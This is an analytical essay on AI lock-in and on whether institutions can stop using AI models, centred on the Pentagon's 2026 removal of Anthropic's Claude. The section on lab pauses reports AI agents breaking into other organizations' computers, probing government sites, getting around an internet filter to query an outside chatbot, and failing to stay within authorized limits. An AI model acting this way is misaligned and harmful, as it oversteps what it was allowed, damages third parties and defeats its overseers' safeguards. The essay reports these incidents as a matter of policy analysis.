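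But short outages make people look more dependent on AI than they are, because people who expect a service to return soon have good reason to wait. Suppose the widow's lawyer can summarize a file in 20 minutes with a model or in two hours by hand. If she expects the model back in an hour, she waits, because she will then have the summary in 80 minutes. She would produce nothing during that hour even if she had lost no skill. She would start reading the file herself if she expected to be without the model until the next day.

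### GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. One of Alfour's readers cited this reversal in the debate about the soft point of no return.

Later events make the case weaker evidence of lock-in. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users' attachment to the model had led OpenAI to restore it in August 2025, but did not prevent the second withdrawal. OpenAI could have kept the model off the service the first time too, though some customers would have been angry. Those customers had GPT-5 from the first day, and many of them missed GPT-4o for its tone, so the episode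 is little evidence of whether anyone could make decisions without a model.

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted about 18 days. That is too long for most customers to wait out, so it is a better test than an outage of whether people can do without AI. But customers could switch to other models, from Anthropic or its competitors. The suspension would be evidence that people can do without AI only if a good share of them did the work themselves, and counting how many came back afterward would not show whether they did.

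### How the US military used Claude

The best-documented attempt to remove a language model from important work is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described its history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

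One of those platforms was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir operates and the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence. Analysts use it to review satellite images and drone footage. People familiar with the work told the BBC that data from Maven went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, TVN24's Polish account of the BBC report.

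By this description, Claude advised and drafted, which are the first two levels of delegation. But it may have come closer to making decisions. A commander who reads one page sees only what the model and the analyst kept, and if analysts accepted nearly every target the models suggested, the models largely determined the list. There is no public data on how often analysts rejected a suggestion.

### The order to remove it

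Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, partly because it said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon replied that no supplier may "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

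Lethal autonomous warfare would be delegation at the fourth level. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who may rule it out, a company through its contract or the government through its laws. The Pentagon's demand does not show that it planned to use Claude this way. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so the military already had full practical control over whether Claude ran.

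On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable to it. The second threat is a sign of how much the Pentagon valued the model.

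Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies using them at various levels six months to do so. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its products off all systems within 180 days. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, explained why removing them would take so long. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," he said in an interview quoted in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

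### Agencies and contractors that stopped quickly

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. The health department told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know how much of its work involved Claude.

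These agencies could evidently stop using one model within days, although they had probably built much less around it than the Pentagon had. The court record doesn't show what their employees did next. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended only Anthropic's models on the AI platform that agencies share, so employees who lost Claude could have been using another company's model a few days later.

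The ban on civilian use did not last. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the orders. In April, according to news reports she cites, NASA began using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only weeks after ending at least some of its access to Anthropic's services. The injunction allowed NASA to return, and a new model with a capability it wanted was enough reason to do so.

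Companies that sell to the government had mixed experiences. Trade associations told the court of canceled contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and said members had to re-engineer their products to keep their defense contracts. Lockheed Martin, the largest defense contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. That is good protection against losing a supplier, but it does not mean Lockheed's engineers could do the same work without any language model.

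### How long the removal took

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

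| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the removal | 0 |
| August 27 | The six months run out | 181 |
| September 10 | Michael puts the move at about 90% | 195 |
| October 5 | The Pentagon announces that use has ended | 220 |

The removal therefore took more than seven months and missed its deadline by over five weeks. Accounts of the last weeks conflict. Michael said in September that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the Pentagon had used Claude in intelligence work and in operations against Iran as recently as the week before its October announcement. The BBC's story, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, relies partly on anonymous contractors and former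 officials. Michael had an interest in showing that the move was going well. Both accounts could be partly right if most of Maven's users had switched and some had not.

Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such systems are "not just plug and play". She is probably right that integration was a large part of the problem. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies have to test a new model before the Pentagon can use it on its systems, and Palantir had to adapt its own software.

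But the 220 days don't measure how long the technical work took. The country was at war from the second day, which made it a bad time to replace a tool that analysts relied on. Some officials may also have expected a settlement. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here". Lin's injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers but reduced the legal pressure to do so. An army that had to remove a model because it was dangerous might do so considerably faster, or might switch it off overnight and accept the disruption.

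How complete the removal is also remains unclear. When asked on television on November 20 whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the statement that all use had ended.

### What the Pentagon used instead

OpenAI's and xAI's models replaced Claude. Michael said that military users of Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He also said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

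Using several models solves the problem he had in mind, that one supplier may fall behind or refuse the Pentagon's terms. But it doesn't keep analysts in practice at sorting the images themselves or make the systems easier to understand. Michael had warned in March that Claude was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases, but the models the Pentagon now depends on are black boxes too. By the summer, according to Lin, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other AI model of that kind.

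Some officials were pushing for more use of AI during the removal. One told Vincent that he requires his team to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. He wants them to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but nobody on such a team would find out how well they work without AI.

Another official said that under the restrictions, work he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home took him four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and the government systems also had AI, though it could not run agents or read his email. If losing the better tools slows him down that much, he is unlikely to want to give up AI altogether. He can still do the work without those tools, though.

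### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27 Lin ruled that the designation under the older law was illegal. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the newer law, which dates from 2018 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). One of the three judges dissented.

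The two courts disagreed about how much a developer can influence a model that someone else runs. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeal judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Their concern would apply to almost any government that buys a model from a company.

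Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

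The dispute therefore entered December 2026 unresolved. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors that rely on Claude for federal work risk breaking their contracts. A victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to use Claude again, since Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The two sides could also settle. Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon's October announcement.

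In April the appeal court refused to suspend the designation. One reason it gave was that judges should not manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Both sides assumed that the military would keep using some technology of this kind.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI laboratories also stopped some of their own work in 2026, after their agents broke into other organizations' computers. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of this training until August 28.

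Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of hacking skills and paused the riskier kinds of training environment for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then announced a pause of all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it had not announced a restart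 by early October. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for that month, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests.

These pauses count against the strongest claims about competition. Both companies gave up time in a close race although no law required it, which the two law firms in the worked example would not do. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and each followed an incident that had embarrassed the company. They do not show that a laboratory would pause over a danger that had not yet caused visible harm, or pause long enough for a competitor to overtake it.

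These delays and pauses also show little about whether customers could work without AI. A law firm with access to an older model could keep using it to draft briefs while OpenAI delayed a new one. Nor does pausing a training run test whether a laboratory's own engineers could write code without AI. Anthropic says that Claude writes most of the code the company merges, and its engineers did not have to write that code themselves when it stopped some training environments. A better test would be for a laboratory to turn off its coding agents for a month and record how much its engineers could still build, repair and explain.

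### Lock-in or the ability to stop

People who fear lock-in and people who doubt it can both find support in these episodes.

| Episode | Read as lock-in | Read as a sign that people can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | Users got around the block | Programmers' output recovered within days |
| GPT-4o | Protests brought it back | OpenAI withdrew it again |
| Civilian agencies | NASA was soon using another Anthropic model | Several agencies cut off Claude within a week |
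| Pentagon | Removal took over seven months | The Pentagon replaced its main model during a war |
| AI laboratories | OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks | Two competitors paused without a legal order |

Predictions of lock-in to a single product have been inaccurate. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay from mid-2026, said Claude was so deeply embedded in the government and its suppliers that the administration would have to "declare victory in the AI contract wars and accept defeat". A few months later the Pentagon announced that it had finished removing Claude. If the Pentagon's account is even roughly accurate, an institution can get rid of a model it uses for some of its most sensitive work, provided that its leaders are determined and a good substitute exists.

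The Pentagon case is weak evidence about dependence on AI in general because there was a substitute. Removing every language model from Maven would be far harder than replacing one, because analysts would have to sort by hand the material that the models had sorted. That might take many more analysts, and the Pentagon would have to worry that an enemy was still using AI. Nobody has tried it, so the case doesn't show whether the military could return to human analysis.

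Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and the government accepted months of disruption from the removal to prevent that. This is more political will than Alfour's description of the soft point suggests. But the government was reacting to a company that openly refused its demands. If dependence grows gradually, as when analysts slowly stop checking the targets that a model suggests, no contract dispute will bring it to the defense secretary's attention.

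Armed forces sometimes prepare to lose a technology they rely on. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, years after dropping the subject, because an enemy might disable GPS. The Pentagon could prepare to lose AI by having some of Maven's analysts work without any language model for a few weeks each year.
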